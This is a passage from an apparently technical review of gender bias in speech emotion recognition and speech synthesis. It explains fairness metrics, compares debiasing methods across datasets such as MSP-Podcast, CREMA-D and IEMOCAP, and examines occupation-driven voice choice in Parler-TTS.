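The two conflict whenever a label is more common for one gender than the other. Suppose a test has 100 clips from women and 100 from men, and raters labelled 40 of the women's clips and 20 of the men's as sad. For both groups, the classifier correctly identifies 80% of the sad clips and wrongly labels 10% of the others as sad.

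| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Clips labelled sad | 40 | 20 |
| Sad clips caught (80%) | 32 | 16 |
| Other clips wrongly flagged (10%) | 6 | 8 |
| Clips the classifier calls sad | 38 | 24 |
| Wrong answers | 14 | 12 |
| F1 for sadness | 82% | 73% |

The classifier meets equalised odds but fails parity, since it labels 38 of the women's clips sad and 24 of the men's. If it labelled 24 of the women's clips sad, with the same number of false alarms, it would recognise only 18 of their 40 sad clips. Gorrostieta, Lotfian and colleagues (2019), in *Gender de-biasing in speech emotion recognition*, chose equalised odds for this kind of reason. Their example is bank lending, where forcing parity can lead a bank to approve people who should not get a loan.

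The classifier treats a sad woman and a sad man identically, yet the last two rows of the table show that F1 is nine points higher for women and the number of wrong answers is lower for men. F1 rises when a label is more common because there are more correct hits relative to false alarms. A gap in F1 can therefore come entirely from a difference in how common the label is among women and men, which matters for the studies below.

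### Women's and men's scores, emotion by emotion

Gorrostieta and colleagues published an early test for gender bias in 2019. Their system predicted activation, meaning how calm or agitated a speaker sounds, on a seven-point scale. They trained it on an early release of MSP-Podcast and measured how closely its predictions agreed with the raters' average ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. The overall score was 0.684, and the score for women's speech was 0.234 lower than for men's.

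Gorrostieta and colleagues consider it a likely cause of their system's poorer results for women that women contributed only 18% of the training clips but 67% of the test clips. They also suspected that the system's acoustic features suited lower-pitched voices better. The system had no pretrained encoder, so the result is weak evidence about current recognisers.

A much larger evaluation came five years later. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Emo-bias*, combined 15 pretrained encoders and one older way of representing sound with six datasets, which made 96 recognisers. The datasets were the four described above plus two more with actors, MSP-IMPROV in English and BIIC-NNIME in Mandarin. The classifier had the same design each time, and it could give a clip more than one emotion. They defined the gap for each emotion as

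gap = women's F1 − men's F1

and summarised each recogniser by the average size of its gaps, ignoring their direction.

Most recognisers had a slightly higher macro-F1 for women, typically by no more than three points. The gaps for individual emotions were much larger. The table shows the emotions in five of the datasets where the gaps, averaged over the best recognisers, were widest.

| Dataset | Women furthest ahead | Men furthest ahead |
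|---|---|---|
| BIIC-Podcast (Mandarin podcasts) | Happiness, by about 29 points | Neutral, by about 25 |
| MSP-Podcast (English podcasts) | Anger, by about 9 | Contempt, by about 7 |
| CREMA-D (English actors) | Happiness, by about 9 | Disgust, by about 4 |
| IEMOCAP (English actors) | Happiness, by about 7 | Neutral, by about 5 |
| MSP-IMPROV (English actors) | Sadness, by about 9 | Neutral, by about 5 |

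In all five datasets, recognisers did better on women's happy clips and men's neutral ones, with few exceptions. Results for other emotions varied. Recognisers identified sadness better in women in MSP-IMPROV and CREMA-D but slightly better in men in MSP-Podcast. In the two Mandarin datasets, F1 was also higher for women on pleasant emotions and for men on unpleasant ones. Two datasets from the same research community are too few to tell whether the language is the cause.

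The average gap between women and men was 8 to 11 points for recognisers trained on BIIC-Podcast with a pretrained encoder, but only about 3 or 4 for those trained on IEMOCAP. Comparisons within IEMOCAP involve just five women and five men, so the smaller gap does not show that it is fairer in general. Recognisers using the older sound representation had the smallest gaps because they recognised emotions too poorly for either gender to score much higher than the other.

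### Training labels and encoders

Because the classifier design never changed, Lin and colleagues looked for the cause of the gaps in the training labels and the encoders. To test the labels, they compared the F1 gaps with how much more often raters had given each emotion to women than to men. The correlation was 0.35 to 1.00 for the datasets with actors and 0.22 to 0.62 for the podcasts. The recognisers therefore usually identified an emotion better in women if raters had heard it more often in women.

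They conclude that the distribution of training labels strongly affects gender bias. The correlations are consistent with this, but part of the effect may come from how F1 is calculated. If an emotion label is also more common in women's test clips, F1 will be higher for women even when the recogniser treats both groups identically, as in the worked example. Reporting recall and false alarms separately would show how much of the gap remains without this effect. The highest correlations, from MSP-IMPROV, are also the least reliable, because that dataset has only four emotions and each correlation is therefore calculated from four points.

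For the encoders, they used a test that Slaughter and others had adapted from word-association research:

1. The encoder processes recordings of women and men, along with recordings of pleasant and unpleasant emotional speech.
2. For each speaker, the test calculates how much closer the encoder's numbers are to those for pleasant speech than to those for unpleasant speech.
3. It compares the average for women with the average for men and divides the difference by the spread.

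All 15 encoders placed women's voices closer to pleasant emotion than men's, by between 0.29 and 1.77 standard deviations. This bias hardly predicted how the finished recognisers behaved. Its correlation with the recognisers' gap between pleasant and unpleasant emotions ranged from −0.58 to 0.56, depending on the dataset and the recordings. With 15 encoders, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.51 to be statistically significant, and the few that were included both positive and negative ones.

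Slaughter and others had concluded that the bias does carry over into emotion recognition. Lin and colleagues point out that the earlier study trained its classifier on only 1,800 clips, whereas theirs used at least 4,000. A classifier trained on more labelled examples probably relies less on the encoder's existing associations. A developer who tested only the encoder for bias could therefore choose one that doesn't produce the fairest emotion recogniser.

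### From one dataset to another

*EMO-Debias* (Lin, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 methods for narrowing these gaps, and *ERM-MinMaxGAP* (2026) tested speech language models. Like most research on narrowing the gaps, these studies raise the question of whether fairness on one dataset carries over to another. *Is It Still Fair?* (Upadhyay, Chien and Lee, 2025) tested this by training a separate yes-or-no classifier for each of four emotions with emotion labels from MSP-Podcast, then evaluating the classifiers on both MSP-Podcast and BIIC-Podcast.

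Whether emotion recognisers worked better for women or men depended on the dataset. Each group's score is the average of the share of clips with the emotion that the recogniser caught and the share of other clips that it correctly rejected, so guessing scores 50%. On anger, one recogniser scored 74% for men and 71% for women in English, but 58% for men and 70% for women in Mandarin. On neutral speech, it was slightly better for women in English (70% against 67%), but in Mandarin it scored 58% for men and only 48% for women, no better than guessing.

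They then took the method that had transferred best and added a fairness correction that used only the English data. The table shows the difference in demographic parity before and after the correction. A difference of 0 means that the classifier gives the label equally often to both genders.

| Emotion | English, before | English, after | Mandarin, before | Mandarin, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
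| Neutral | 0.352 | 0.121 | 0.541 | 0.320 |
| Happiness | 0.375 | 0.135 | 0.540 | 0.411 |
| Anger | 0.380 | 0.159 | 0.534 | 0.321 |
| Sadness | 0.356 | 0.277 | 0.567 | 0.404 |

The correction reduced the parity difference in Mandarin for all four emotions, including anger, where it fell from 0.534 to 0.321. Upadhyay and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the correction failed to generalise, citing anger as a case with no improvement. Even after the correction, the recogniser was about as unfair in Mandarin as the uncorrected one had been in English. The benefit in Mandarin was smaller on equalised odds, where the average difference fell from 0.52 to 0.44.

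Small differences between methods in this study mean little, because a second table in the paper gives 0.111 instead of 0.159 for the corrected English anger classifier, and the other figures for that method differ too. The gap between the two languages is large enough to remain despite these discrepancies. Language may not be the only cause, however, since the two datasets also have different speakers, topics and raters.

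### A gap measured by error

Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller (2026), in *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition*, wanted a measure that accounts for several characteristics of a speaker at once. They fine-tuned two popular encoders, HuBERT and WavLM, on CREMA-D. HuBERT got 67% or 69% of the test clips right (the paper gives both figures) and WavLM got 62%. The measure works as follows:

1. For each test clip and each emotion, the software calculates an error, −log(p) if the clip has that emotion and −log(1 − p) if it does not, where p is the probability the recogniser gave to the emotion. A confident wrong answer therefore costs much more than a hesitant one.
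2. A small second model learns to predict these errors from the speaker's sex, age group, race and ethnicity, together with 100 of the encoder's numbers for the clip.
3. The weight that this model gives to sex is the score. A positive score means more error for men, and a negative score means more error for women.

| Emotion | HuBERT | WavLM |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| Fear | 0.055 | 0.071 |
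| Anger | −0.004 | −0.025 |
| Disgust | −0.027 | −0.023 |
| Neutral | −0.057 | −0.058 |
| Sadness | −0.068 | −0.073 |

Women had more error than men on four of the six emotions, but the largest difference by far was for happiness, where men had more error. For every emotion, the difference was in the same direction with both encoders. Ogunnubi and colleagues suggest that women may have had more error because CREMA-D includes more men, but this cannot explain the cases where men had more error.

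These results agree with *Emo-bias* on happiness and disgust in CREMA-D but contradict it on sadness, where *Emo-bias* found F1 about eight points higher for women. Different labels may explain this. *Emo-bias* used raters' votes, and if raters heard sadness more often in women, F1 would favour women. Ogunnubi and colleagues describe the emotions as evenly distributed, which suggests that they used the emotions the actors had to portray. Women and men would then have equal shares of sad clips, and the advantage would disappear.

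To check their measure, Ogunnubi and colleagues simulated recogniser outputs with known biases. Their scores had a correlation of 0.82 with those biases, compared with 0.59 for a standard measure based on equal opportunity. The difference in false alarms did almost as well, with an absolute correlation of 0.79. On real speech, an encoder's numbers usually reveal the speaker's gender, so the second model may attribute part of a gender effect to those numbers instead of to sex. The score could then be too small or even have the wrong sign.

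The split between training and test clips was random, so the recognisers were almost certainly tested on actors they had already heard in training. Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, argue that this common practice inflates results. Papers on emotion recognition often report accuracy above 90%, but the models fail on new speakers, possibly because they learned individual voices instead of emotional cues. The gender gap measured on 91 familiar actors may differ from the gap among new speakers, whom any real product has to serve.

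### Whose judgement is the label?

All of these scores measure agreement with raters, and raters disagree. *Achieving Fair Speech Emotion Recognition via Perceptual Fairness* (Chien and Lee, 2023) compared the final label of each clip in IEMOCAP with the emotion chosen by the dataset's two male raters and the emotion chosen by its four female raters. The label matched the men's choice for 81% of the clips and the women's for 60%.

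The men's and women's choices differed on 4,324 of the 7,362 clips. The table shows whose choice became the label in those cases.

| Final label | Clips in dispute | Matched the men | Matched the women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1,323 | 87% | 13% |
| Happiness | 446 | 70% | 30% |
| Anger | 628 | 85% | 15% |
| Sadness | 628 | 78% | 22% |
| Frustration | 1,299 | 34% | 66% |

The labels mostly matched the men's votes, which is odd because the group had twice as many women as men. One possible reason is that the two men agreed with each other slightly more than the four women did, so their votes were less likely to split. But with only two men, their personal habits may matter more than their gender.

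Chien and Lee (2024), in *An Investigation of Group versus Individual Fairness*, compared IEMOCAP with BIIC-Podcast, which had 89 raters, 30 of them men. In BIIC-Podcast, the label matched the women's choice for 70% of the clips and the men's for 64%, a much smaller difference than in IEMOCAP and in the other direction. Raters still disagreed a great deal in both datasets. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.45 in IEMOCAP and 0.42 in BIIC-Podcast, and between 0.22 and 0.33 for single emotions. Hiring more raters therefore reduces the influence of any one person but doesn't produce a consensus.

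Raters also have expectations about speakers. In their survey of fairness in speech technology, Lin and colleagues describe research in which listeners recognised emotions more accurately in speakers from their own culture, and another study in which listeners more often judged men's speech than women's to show signs of Alzheimer's disease. They warn that such judgements become the "ground truth" that models learn from.

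It is less clear whether raters hear women's emotions differently from men's. In *Detecting gender differences in perception of emotion in crowdsourced data*, Memon, Dhamyal and colleagues (2019) had 3,343 people rate 17,600 clips from podcasts and television news by adjusting a cartoon face. Women gave higher ratings than men for how pleasant, intense and dominant the speakers sounded. The speaker's gender did not significantly affect either group's ratings.

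This is evidence against raters simply stereotyping women as generally more emotional. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, because nobody knew what the speakers felt. Women and men in news and podcasts may also talk about different things, which could hide a difference in how raters hear them. Only 2,251 clips had a female speaker, while 13,100 had a male speaker.

If raters do have a stereotype, equalised odds cannot detect it. In the earlier example, raters labelled 40 of the women's clips and 20 of the men's as sad. Suppose that only 20 speakers in each group were actually sad, and that raters mistook another 20 women for sad because they expected women to be. The classifier still meets equalised odds as researchers would measure it, because in both groups it catches 80% of the clips labelled sad and flags 10% of the others. But of the 80 women who were not sad, it flags 16 of the 20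 who were mislabelled and 6 of the other 60, a total of 22, or 27.5%. Of the 80 men who were not sad, it flags 8, or 10%.

The classifier fails demographic parity because it labels 38 women and 24 men as sad. It would also fail if the women really had been sad more often. Neither criterion can show whether the women really were sad more often without evidence independent of the raters, such as the speakers' own reports of how they felt.

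### Can a voice reveal an emotion at all?

Some critics object to emotion recognition itself. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act notes that people express emotions very differently across cultures and situations, and that even one person's expression varies over time. It describes systems that infer emotions as unreliable and hard to generalise. If that is right, a system could be equally accurate for women and men without its answers being meaningful for either.

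Emotion recognisers are usually said to predict how a speaker comes across to listeners, which researchers can measure. Memon and colleagues distinguish expressing an emotion, when a speaker conveys an inner state, from perceiving it, when a listener infers that state. Listeners can infer emotions well in favourable conditions. In *MES-P* (2018), a Mandarin dataset that records both the speaker's intended emotion and listeners' judgements, seven listeners recognised the intended emotion 87% of the time on average, with individual scores from 79% to 94%.

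The speakers in that dataset were trying to convey a particular emotion, however, and people on the phone or in a job interview may be trying to hide one.

The reply works for uses that depend on how someone sounds, such as alerting a call-centre worker that a caller sounds angry to most people. It is much weaker for monitoring mental health or assessing job applicants, where the software's user wants to know what the speaker feels. It also makes the raters' expectations more important, because if the aim is to predict what listeners hear, a recogniser that reproduces their stereotypes about women is working as intended.

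Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has prohibited selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies even if a system works equally well for women and men. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

According to the European Commission's guidelines, the ban stops a call centre from using voice software to track its employees' emotions, but not from tracking whether customers sound angry or impatient.

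## Which methods make emotion recognition fairer, and at what cost?

Developers can narrow the gender gaps in emotion recognition by changing how much each training clip counts, altering the voices in the clips, or changing the training objective. Most researchers test one method on data they chose themselves. Lin and colleagues tested all 13 methods in *EMO-Debias* on the same clips from MSP-Podcast and CREMA-D, using a classifier that can assign more than one emotion to a clip.

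They first widened the gender gap by skewing the training data for each emotion towards whichever gender was already more common, at ratios of 5, 10, 20 and 40 to one. At 20 to one, the MSP-Podcast training set had 3,357 angry clips from men and 167 from women, and 2,051 sad clips from women and 102 from men. The test clips kept their original mix.

For each emotion, they measured the difference between women's and men's recall (also called the true-positive rate) and combined the differences into one number:

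recall gap = √(average over emotions of (women's recall − men's recall)²)

Squaring gives large differences more influence and removes their direction, so the number does not show which gender does worse. The researchers calculated the gap in false positives the same way.

Even with equal numbers, the recall gap was 8 percentage points on MSP-Podcast and 10 on CREMA-D. It grew to 21 and 31 points as the imbalance rose to 40 to one. Over the same range, macro-F1 fell from 68% to 64% on CREMA-D but hardly changed on MSP-Podcast (41% and 42%), although the recall gap there more than doubled.

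The table shows some of the methods at a ratio of 20 to one, with the WavLM encoder. F1 is in per cent and the gaps are in percentage points.

| Method | MSP-Podcast: F1 | Recall gap | False-alarm gap | CREMA-D: F1 | Recall gap | False-alarm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43 | 19 | 16 | 65 | 28 | 13 |
| Downsampling | 35 | 9 | 6 | 60 | 9 | 7 |
| Reweighting | 37 | 8 | 6 | 65 | 17 | 8 |
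| Group-adjusted robust optimisation | 42 | 16 | 12 | 62 | 19 | 13 |
| Gap penalty | 42 | 17 | 14 | 65 | 27 | 13 |
| Learning from failure | 42 | 18 | 15 | 66 | 27 | 13 |
| Low-variance regularisation | 43 | 18 | 13 | 64 | 21 | 9 |
| Adversarial training | 39 | 52 | 29 | 64 | 64 | 19 |

### Changing how much each clip counts

Reweighting keeps all the clips but gives more influence to those from the rarer gender. A common version works like this:

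1. Count the clips from women and from men for each emotion.
2. Give each clip a weight equal to the number of clips with that emotion, divided by twice the number from the speaker's gender.
3. During training, multiply the error on each clip by its weight.

For the angry clips above, each woman's clip gets a weight of 3,524 / (2 × 167) ≈ 10.6 and each man's gets 3,524 / (2 × 3,357) ≈ 0.52, so each gender has a total weight of 1,762. Downsampling also balances the genders, by discarding 3,190 of the men's angry clips. That loss of data probably explains why it had the lowest F1 on MSP-Podcast in the table.

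Lin and colleagues consider reweighting the most effective method for developers who have gender labels. They describe its F1 as comparable to that of ordinary training, which is true on CREMA-D, but on MSP-Podcast F1 fell by six points with WavLM and five with XLSR, the other encoder they tested. The share of correct yes-or-no decisions about emotions rose from 72% to 75%, but most of those decisions are easy rejections, so F1 is the better measure.

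The experiment also suits reweighting, because the researchers created the kind of imbalance that reweighting corrects. Reweighting can do less about a gap that comes from the raters or from a change of language. When Upadhyay and colleagues corrected an emotion recogniser using only English data, a large gap remained in Mandarin.

Just Train Twice looks for neglected clips without using gender labels. As *Distributionally robust self-supervised learning for tabular data* (2024) describes it, the method has these steps:

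1. Train a classifier on all the data in the ordinary way.
2. Collect the examples it gets wrong.
3. Train again, with a weight above 1 for those examples and a weight of 1 for all others.

The second round minimises

total error = sum over examples of (weight × error)

With 102 sad clips from men and 2,051 from women, the first classifier will probably miss many of the men's clips, and the second round then gives those clips more weight. The drawback for emotion recognition is that a classifier also gets clips wrong because the raters disagreed or the label is doubtful, and those clips gain weight too.

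*EMO-Debias* does not include Just Train Twice among its 13 methods. The closest result is in *CO-VADA* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which gave more weight to the CREMA-D clips that were difficult for an early classifier. The recall gap fell from 27.8 to 25.9 points, and F1 rose from 65.1% to 65.9%.

Learning from failure, which *EMO-Debias* does include, is similar but trains two classifiers side by side. One is deliberately prone to shortcuts, and the weight of each clip for the other is

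weight = error of the shortcut classifier / (error of the shortcut classifier + error of the main classifier)

If the shortcut classifier has an error of 0.1 on a clip and the main one 0.9, the clip's weight is 0.1; if the errors are 2.0 and 0.5, it is 0.8. Lin and colleagues name this method as one of their two most robust, but with WavLM it narrowed the recall gap by only one point on each dataset. With that encoder, no method that worked without gender labels got the gap on MSP-Podcast below 18 points, while reweighting got it down to 8.

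The researchers preferred low-variance regularisation when gender labels are missing. This method pulls the encoder's representations of clips with the same emotion closer together. But with XLSR, it widened the recall gap on MSP-Podcast from 18 to 25 points.

### Changing the voices

If most happy clips in the training data come from women, a classifier may learn to associate the sound of a woman's voice with happiness. CO-VADA tries to break such links by giving the same emotional delivery to different voices. It needs no gender labels:

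1. Train a classifier and stop early, when it has probably learned only the easiest patterns.
2. For each emotion, measure its error on every clip with that emotion.
3. Split the clips into an easy half and a difficult half. The easy half probably fits the shortcut and the difficult half goes against it.
4. Pair clips from the two halves at random, and use voice-conversion software to give the easy clip the voice of the speaker in the difficult one.
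5. Add the converted clips to the original data and train a new classifier.

In the happiness example, this would tend to produce a woman's happy delivery in a man's voice.

Tsai and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on CREMA-D, again with a gender imbalance of about 20 to one:

| Training | F1 | Recall gap | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.1 | 27.8 | 10.3 |
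| More weight on difficult clips | 65.9 | 25.9 | 9.7 |
| Converted voices, random pairs | 65.2 | 24.0 | 8.8 |
| Full CO-VADA | 65.3 | 23.3 | 8.2 |

Most of the improvement came from using converted voices. Selecting the clips by difficulty narrowed the recall gap by another 0.7 points, which is less than the variation Tsai and colleagues got by stopping the early classifier at different points (23.1 to 24.5). The gap shrank by about five points for fear, neutral speech and disgust, but by less than one point for anger and for happiness, which had the widest gap to begin with.

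Reweighting with gender labels did better than CO-VADA under almost identical conditions. *EMO-Debias* used the same dataset, the same imbalance and a version of the same encoder, and reweighting reduced the recall gap to 17 points with no loss of F1. CO-VADA is therefore mainly useful where nobody has recorded the speakers' gender.

On MSP-Podcast, CO-VADA had the smallest recall gap of the seven corrections that Tsai and colleagues compared. On MSP-IMPROV, the method in *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Multi-Label Speech Emotion Recognition* (Lin, Chou and Lee, 2025) beat CO-VADA on both fairness and F1. It infers speaker groups from similarities between voices, then reweights the groups. It did poorly on the other two datasets, so no method that works without gender labels was best on all three.

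Voice conversion has drawbacks that these scores don't measure. In their survey of fairness in speech technology, Lin and colleagues warn that it also changes rhythm and speaking rate, which carry emotion, and that people who agreed to be recorded may not have agreed to have their voices changed.

### Changing the training objective

Ordinary training minimises the average error, so the larger group dominates. Robust optimisation minimises the error of whichever group currently does worst. The group-adjusted version adds an allowance for small groups, because a classifier can memorise a few clips and appear to serve that group well:

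error to minimise = largest value over groups of (average error + λ / √number of clips in the group)

λ sets the size of the allowance. On CREMA-D, the method cut the recall gap from 28 to 19 points and lowered F1 by three points. On MSP-Podcast, it lowered F1 by one point and the recall gap by three, while reweighting lowered F1 by six points and the gap by eleven.

Lin and colleagues also tried the most direct approach, penalizing the gaps in recall and false alarms. This had almost no effect with WavLM. With XLSR, it narrowed the recall gap by three points on both datasets, but F1 fell by three points on MSP-Podcast and four on CREMA-D.

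Adversarial training, which hides gender from the classifier, had the strangest results in the benchmark. It brought the classifier closer to demographic parity but more than doubled the recall gap on both datasets. Lin and colleagues suggest that removing gender also disrupts the relationships between emotions that occur together. A scoring error seems at least as likely. On CREMA-D, the gap in F1 between women and men was 66 points while overall F1 was 64%. That would require an F1 of roughly 95% for one gender and 30% for the other, which is hard to believe when ordinary training scored 65%.

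Upadhyay and colleagues got better results from adversarial training in recognisers that judged one emotion at a time. Their method uses clips from both the English and the Mandarin podcasts, and needs to know the gender of the speakers in both:

total error = emotion error + 0.5 × gender-similarity error − 0.5 × gender-classification error

The last term trains the model to hide gender. The middle term brings clips from speakers of the same gender closer together across the two languages and pushes women's and men's clips apart. This partly works against hiding gender, but results were worse without the middle term. Averaged over four emotions, the demographic parity difference in Mandarin was 0.23, compared with 0.39 for reweighting on the English data alone. The difference in equalised odds fell from 0.42 to 0.24.

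The reported drop in recognition performance in Mandarin was 1.2 to 2.5 points, depending on the emotion. That estimate is rough, because the paper's overall scores are higher than its separate scores for women and for men.

### Correcting for the raters

The methods above accept the training labels as correct. Chien and Lee tried to correct for the gender of the people who supplied them, using IEMOCAP, where the men's and women's choices differed on more than half of the clips. Their 2023 method has two stages. The first trains the recogniser with

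total error = emotion error − rater-gender error + α × distance

Subtracting the rater-gender error is also adversarial training, but it hides the raters' gender instead of the speaker's. The distance term measures how far the recogniser's internal numbers associated with men's judgements would have to move to match those associated with women's. The weight α is small.

On the disputed clips, the average parity difference across five emotions fell from 0.45 to 0.24. An existing general-purpose method also reached 0.24, so targeting the raters specifically added little on this measure. Average F1 on all clips fell from 74.0% to 71.3%. It fell by 8.9 points for neutral speech but rose by 6.7 for frustration.

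On the clips where men and women agreed, Chien and Lee describe the loss as slight, citing drops of 0.8 to 2.0 points for four emotions. They omit the fifth, sadness, for which F1 fell from 88.5% to 80.0%.

The second stage lets users choose whether the answer should follow the men's labels, the women's labels or neither. Separate predictions were much more accurate than those of an ordinary classifier. F1 for the men's frustration labels, for example, rose from 62% to 85%. But the "male" setting may mostly reflect how IEMOCAP's two male raters label emotions.

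### When similar clips get different answers

Demographic parity and equalised odds compare groups. Individual fairness requires that similar clips get similar answers, whoever is speaking. A common way to measure it is the consistency score:

consistency = 1 − average difference between a clip's answer and the average answer for its 20 most similar clips

If the recogniser labels a clip sad and gives the same label to 15 of its 20 neighbours, the difference for that clip is 0.25. A score of 1 means neighbours always get the same label.

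In 2024, Chien and Lee tested whether their rater correction affects consistency. They hid the raters' gender for a growing share of the disputed clips, from none to all. The parity difference tended to shrink, but consistency dropped markedly once the share passed 70%. The drop in consistency was mostly under 4% in IEMOCAP but reached about 20% in BIIC-Podcast, which had far more raters and so more varied opinions.

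They then sorted the disputed clips by how far apart the two groups were in the recogniser's numbers, and closed the distance for one quarter of the clips at a time. For neutral speech in BIIC-Podcast, closing the largest distances instead of the smallest improved the parity difference only from 0.426 to 0.402, while consistency fell from 0.675 to 0.508. Consistency may have suffered most there because forcing distant groups together changes which clips are neighbours.

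The trade-off appeared on both datasets, but these experiments compared groups of raters and tested only methods that hide gender or close distances. Reweighting might behave differently. *Only Subsets Matters* (2026), a later paper on speakers' gender, reports that most clips benefit from a group correction during training, followed by an adjustment that makes answers to similar clips more consistent. A small share of clips remained difficult to treat fairly. They had unusual emotion ratings and very variable sound, and a disproportionate number came from a few speakers.

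### Speech language models in three languages

All the methods discussed so far adjust a model built to recognise emotions. A speech language model can also identify the emotion in a recording when a user asks. *ERM-MinMaxGAP* tests five such models on MELD-ST, a set of English, Japanese and German clips derived from the television series *Friends*, with seven emotion labels. The models received either the recording alone or the recording with a correct transcript.

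The gap in the table is the average absolute difference between women and men in recall, false alarms, F1 and accuracy, in percentage points. This F1 gives more weight to common emotions.

| Model | Speech only: F1 | Gap | With transcript: F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 34.9 | 5.5 | 34.6 | 4.4 |
| Voxtral Mini | 44.8 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o mini audio | 45.9 | 4.4 | 52.7 | 5.0 |
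| Kimi-Audio | 40.3 | 5.3 | 42.3 | 4.0 |
| Ultravox 0.4 | 27.4 | 1.9 | 32.5 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2-Audio after ERM-MinMaxGAP training | 51.4 | 4.3 | 57.7 | 3.5 |

Adding a transcript to the speech improved F1 for four of the five untrained models, but it widened the gender gap for GPT-4o mini audio and Ultravox. The effect on the gap varied by language. For GPT-4o mini audio, the gap shrank in English (from 6.0 to 4.2) but grew in German (3.7 to 6.0) and Japanese (2.6 to 4.3). For Qwen2-Audio, it grew in English and shrank in German and Japanese. The average understates the differences in recall, which were more than nine points on speech alone for every untrained model except Ultravox.

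The training method, also called ERM-MinMaxGAP, starts from ordinary fine-tuning, which minimises the average error (ERM stands for empirical risk minimisation). It adds a penalty for the language with the widest gender gap:

gap in a language = |women's average error − men's average error|

total error = average error + λ × (largest gap in any language)²

Suppose the gaps are 0.10 in English, 0.05 in German and 0.30 in Japanese. Only the Japanese gap counts, and it adds 0.09 × λ to the total. If the penalty used the average across languages instead, small gaps in English and German could hide a large one in Japanese.

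The weight λ starts at 0 and changes during training according to the gap on a separate set of clips:

new λ = old λ + 0.5 × (measured gap − 0.02), kept between 0 and 10

If the measured gap is 0.12, the penalty weight λ rises by 0.05, so the model can learn the task before the penalty becomes strong. Fixed weights worked badly. At λ = 10, the gap on speech alone fell to 2.5 points, but F1 fell to 29.7%, below Qwen2-Audio's score with no training on this data.

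The paper's headline gains are 5.5 points of F1 on speech alone and 5.0 with a transcript, but these come from comparing the fine-tuned model with GPT-4o mini audio, which had no training on MELD-ST. Comparing the method with ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen2-Audio shows how much the penalty itself contributes:

| Training of Qwen2-Audio | Speech only: F1 | Gap | With transcript: F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
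| None | 34.9 | 5.5 | 34.6 | 4.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.5 | 5.0 | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| ERM-MinMaxGAP | 51.4 | 4.3 | 57.7 | 3.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for most of the gain in F1. The penalty added 3.9 points on speech alone and narrowed the gap by 0.6, but with a transcript it left the gap slightly wider. On German speech without a transcript, the model trained with the penalty still had a 9.2-point difference in accuracy between women and men, larger than for any of the untrained models. The penalty equalises average training error, but groups with the same average error can still have different shares of correct answers.

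These results come from one dataset and a single random starting point, so differences of half a point may be chance.

The evidence for gender gaps in untrained Qwen2-Audio is stronger. *Multiclass Fairness Analysis of Qwen2-Audio in Speech Emotion Recognition* (D'Asaro, Márquez Villacís and colleagues, 2026) reports average recall gaps between women and men of 7.4 to 12.4 points on five English datasets. On MELD, the *Friends* dataset from which MELD-ST derives, the gap was 9.9 points, compared with 7.7 for the English clips in *ERM-MinMaxGAP*. Six main characters account for 2,156 of MELD's 2,610 test clips, so a gender gap there is largely a difference between three actresses and three actors, and the other four datasets are better evidence.

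D'Asaro and colleagues also report much larger gaps in overall accuracy, up to 46.6 points on RAVDESS, a set of recordings by 24 actors. But women and men act the same mix of emotions in RAVDESS, so the accuracy gap cannot be much larger than the average recall gap, which was 12.4 points. The accuracy figures probably contain an error or measure something else.

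## Does speech synthesis treat women's and men's voices alike?

Listeners hear almost every synthetic voice as female or male, so a speech synthesis system can be biased in which voice it uses when nobody specifies one. It can also be biased in how well it imitates women's and men's voices. The scores researchers use to compare synthetic voices may be biased too, because they come from listeners or from software trained on listeners' ratings.

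### Which voice the system chooses

Some synthesis systems take both the words to speak and a written instruction about how to speak them. If the instruction names only an occupation, the system chooses the gender of the voice. Kuan and Lee (2025), in *Gender Bias in Instruction-Guided Speech Synthesis Models*, tested this with four versions of Parler-TTS, a freely downloadable system. Large v1 has 2.2 billion weights and was trained on 45,000 hours of speech. Mini v1 has 880 million weights and was trained on the same amount. Mini v0.1 is the same size as Mini v1 but was trained on only 10,500 hours, and Mini Expresso is Mini v0.1 fine-tuned on another speech dataset.

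The test worked as follows:

1. Kuan and Lee collected 109 occupations from an existing gender-bias dataset and from suggestions by GPT-4o.
2. They put each occupation into five instructions, such as "Act like a nurse" and "Imagine yourself as a nurse".
3. For each instruction, the system spoke ten everyday sentences ten times each, which gave 500 clips per occupation.
4. A classifier labelled every clip female or male. On a sample of 400 clips, its labels matched the majority verdict of three human listeners 98% of the time.

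They also tested each model without mentioning an occupation, using an empty instruction, general instructions such as "Act like a person", and ten sentences about weather and scenery. The table shows the percentage of clips with a female voice.

| Instruction | Large v1 | Mini v1 | Mini v0.1 | Mini Expresso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 71 | 12 | 21 |
| Nurse | 99 | 99 | 76 | 97 |
| Teacher | 95 | 91 | 28 | 70 |
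| Manager | 61 | 64 | 18 | 47 |
| Electrician | 63 | 89 | 10 | 32 |
| Fisherman | 10 | 50 | 15 | 39 |
| CEO | 93 | 87 | 18 | 51 |
| Sheriff | 99 | 97 | 74 | 96 |

Some of the shifts are large and follow stereotypes. Mini v0.1 used a female voice for 12% of clips without an instruction and for 76% when told to act like a nurse. Large v1 used one for 76% of clips without an instruction and for 10% when told to act like a fisherman. But contrary to stereotype, both models gave sheriffs a female voice almost as often as nurses, and Large v1 used one for 93% of CEO clips.

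Kuan and Lee list electricians among the occupations with a consistent male bias, but Mini v1 gave them a female voice 89% of the time, compared with 71% without an instruction. The apparent bias also depends on the baseline. Mini Expresso gave fishermen a female voice 39% of the time, which is nearly twice its rate without an instruction (21%) but well below its average for the sentences about scenery (64%).

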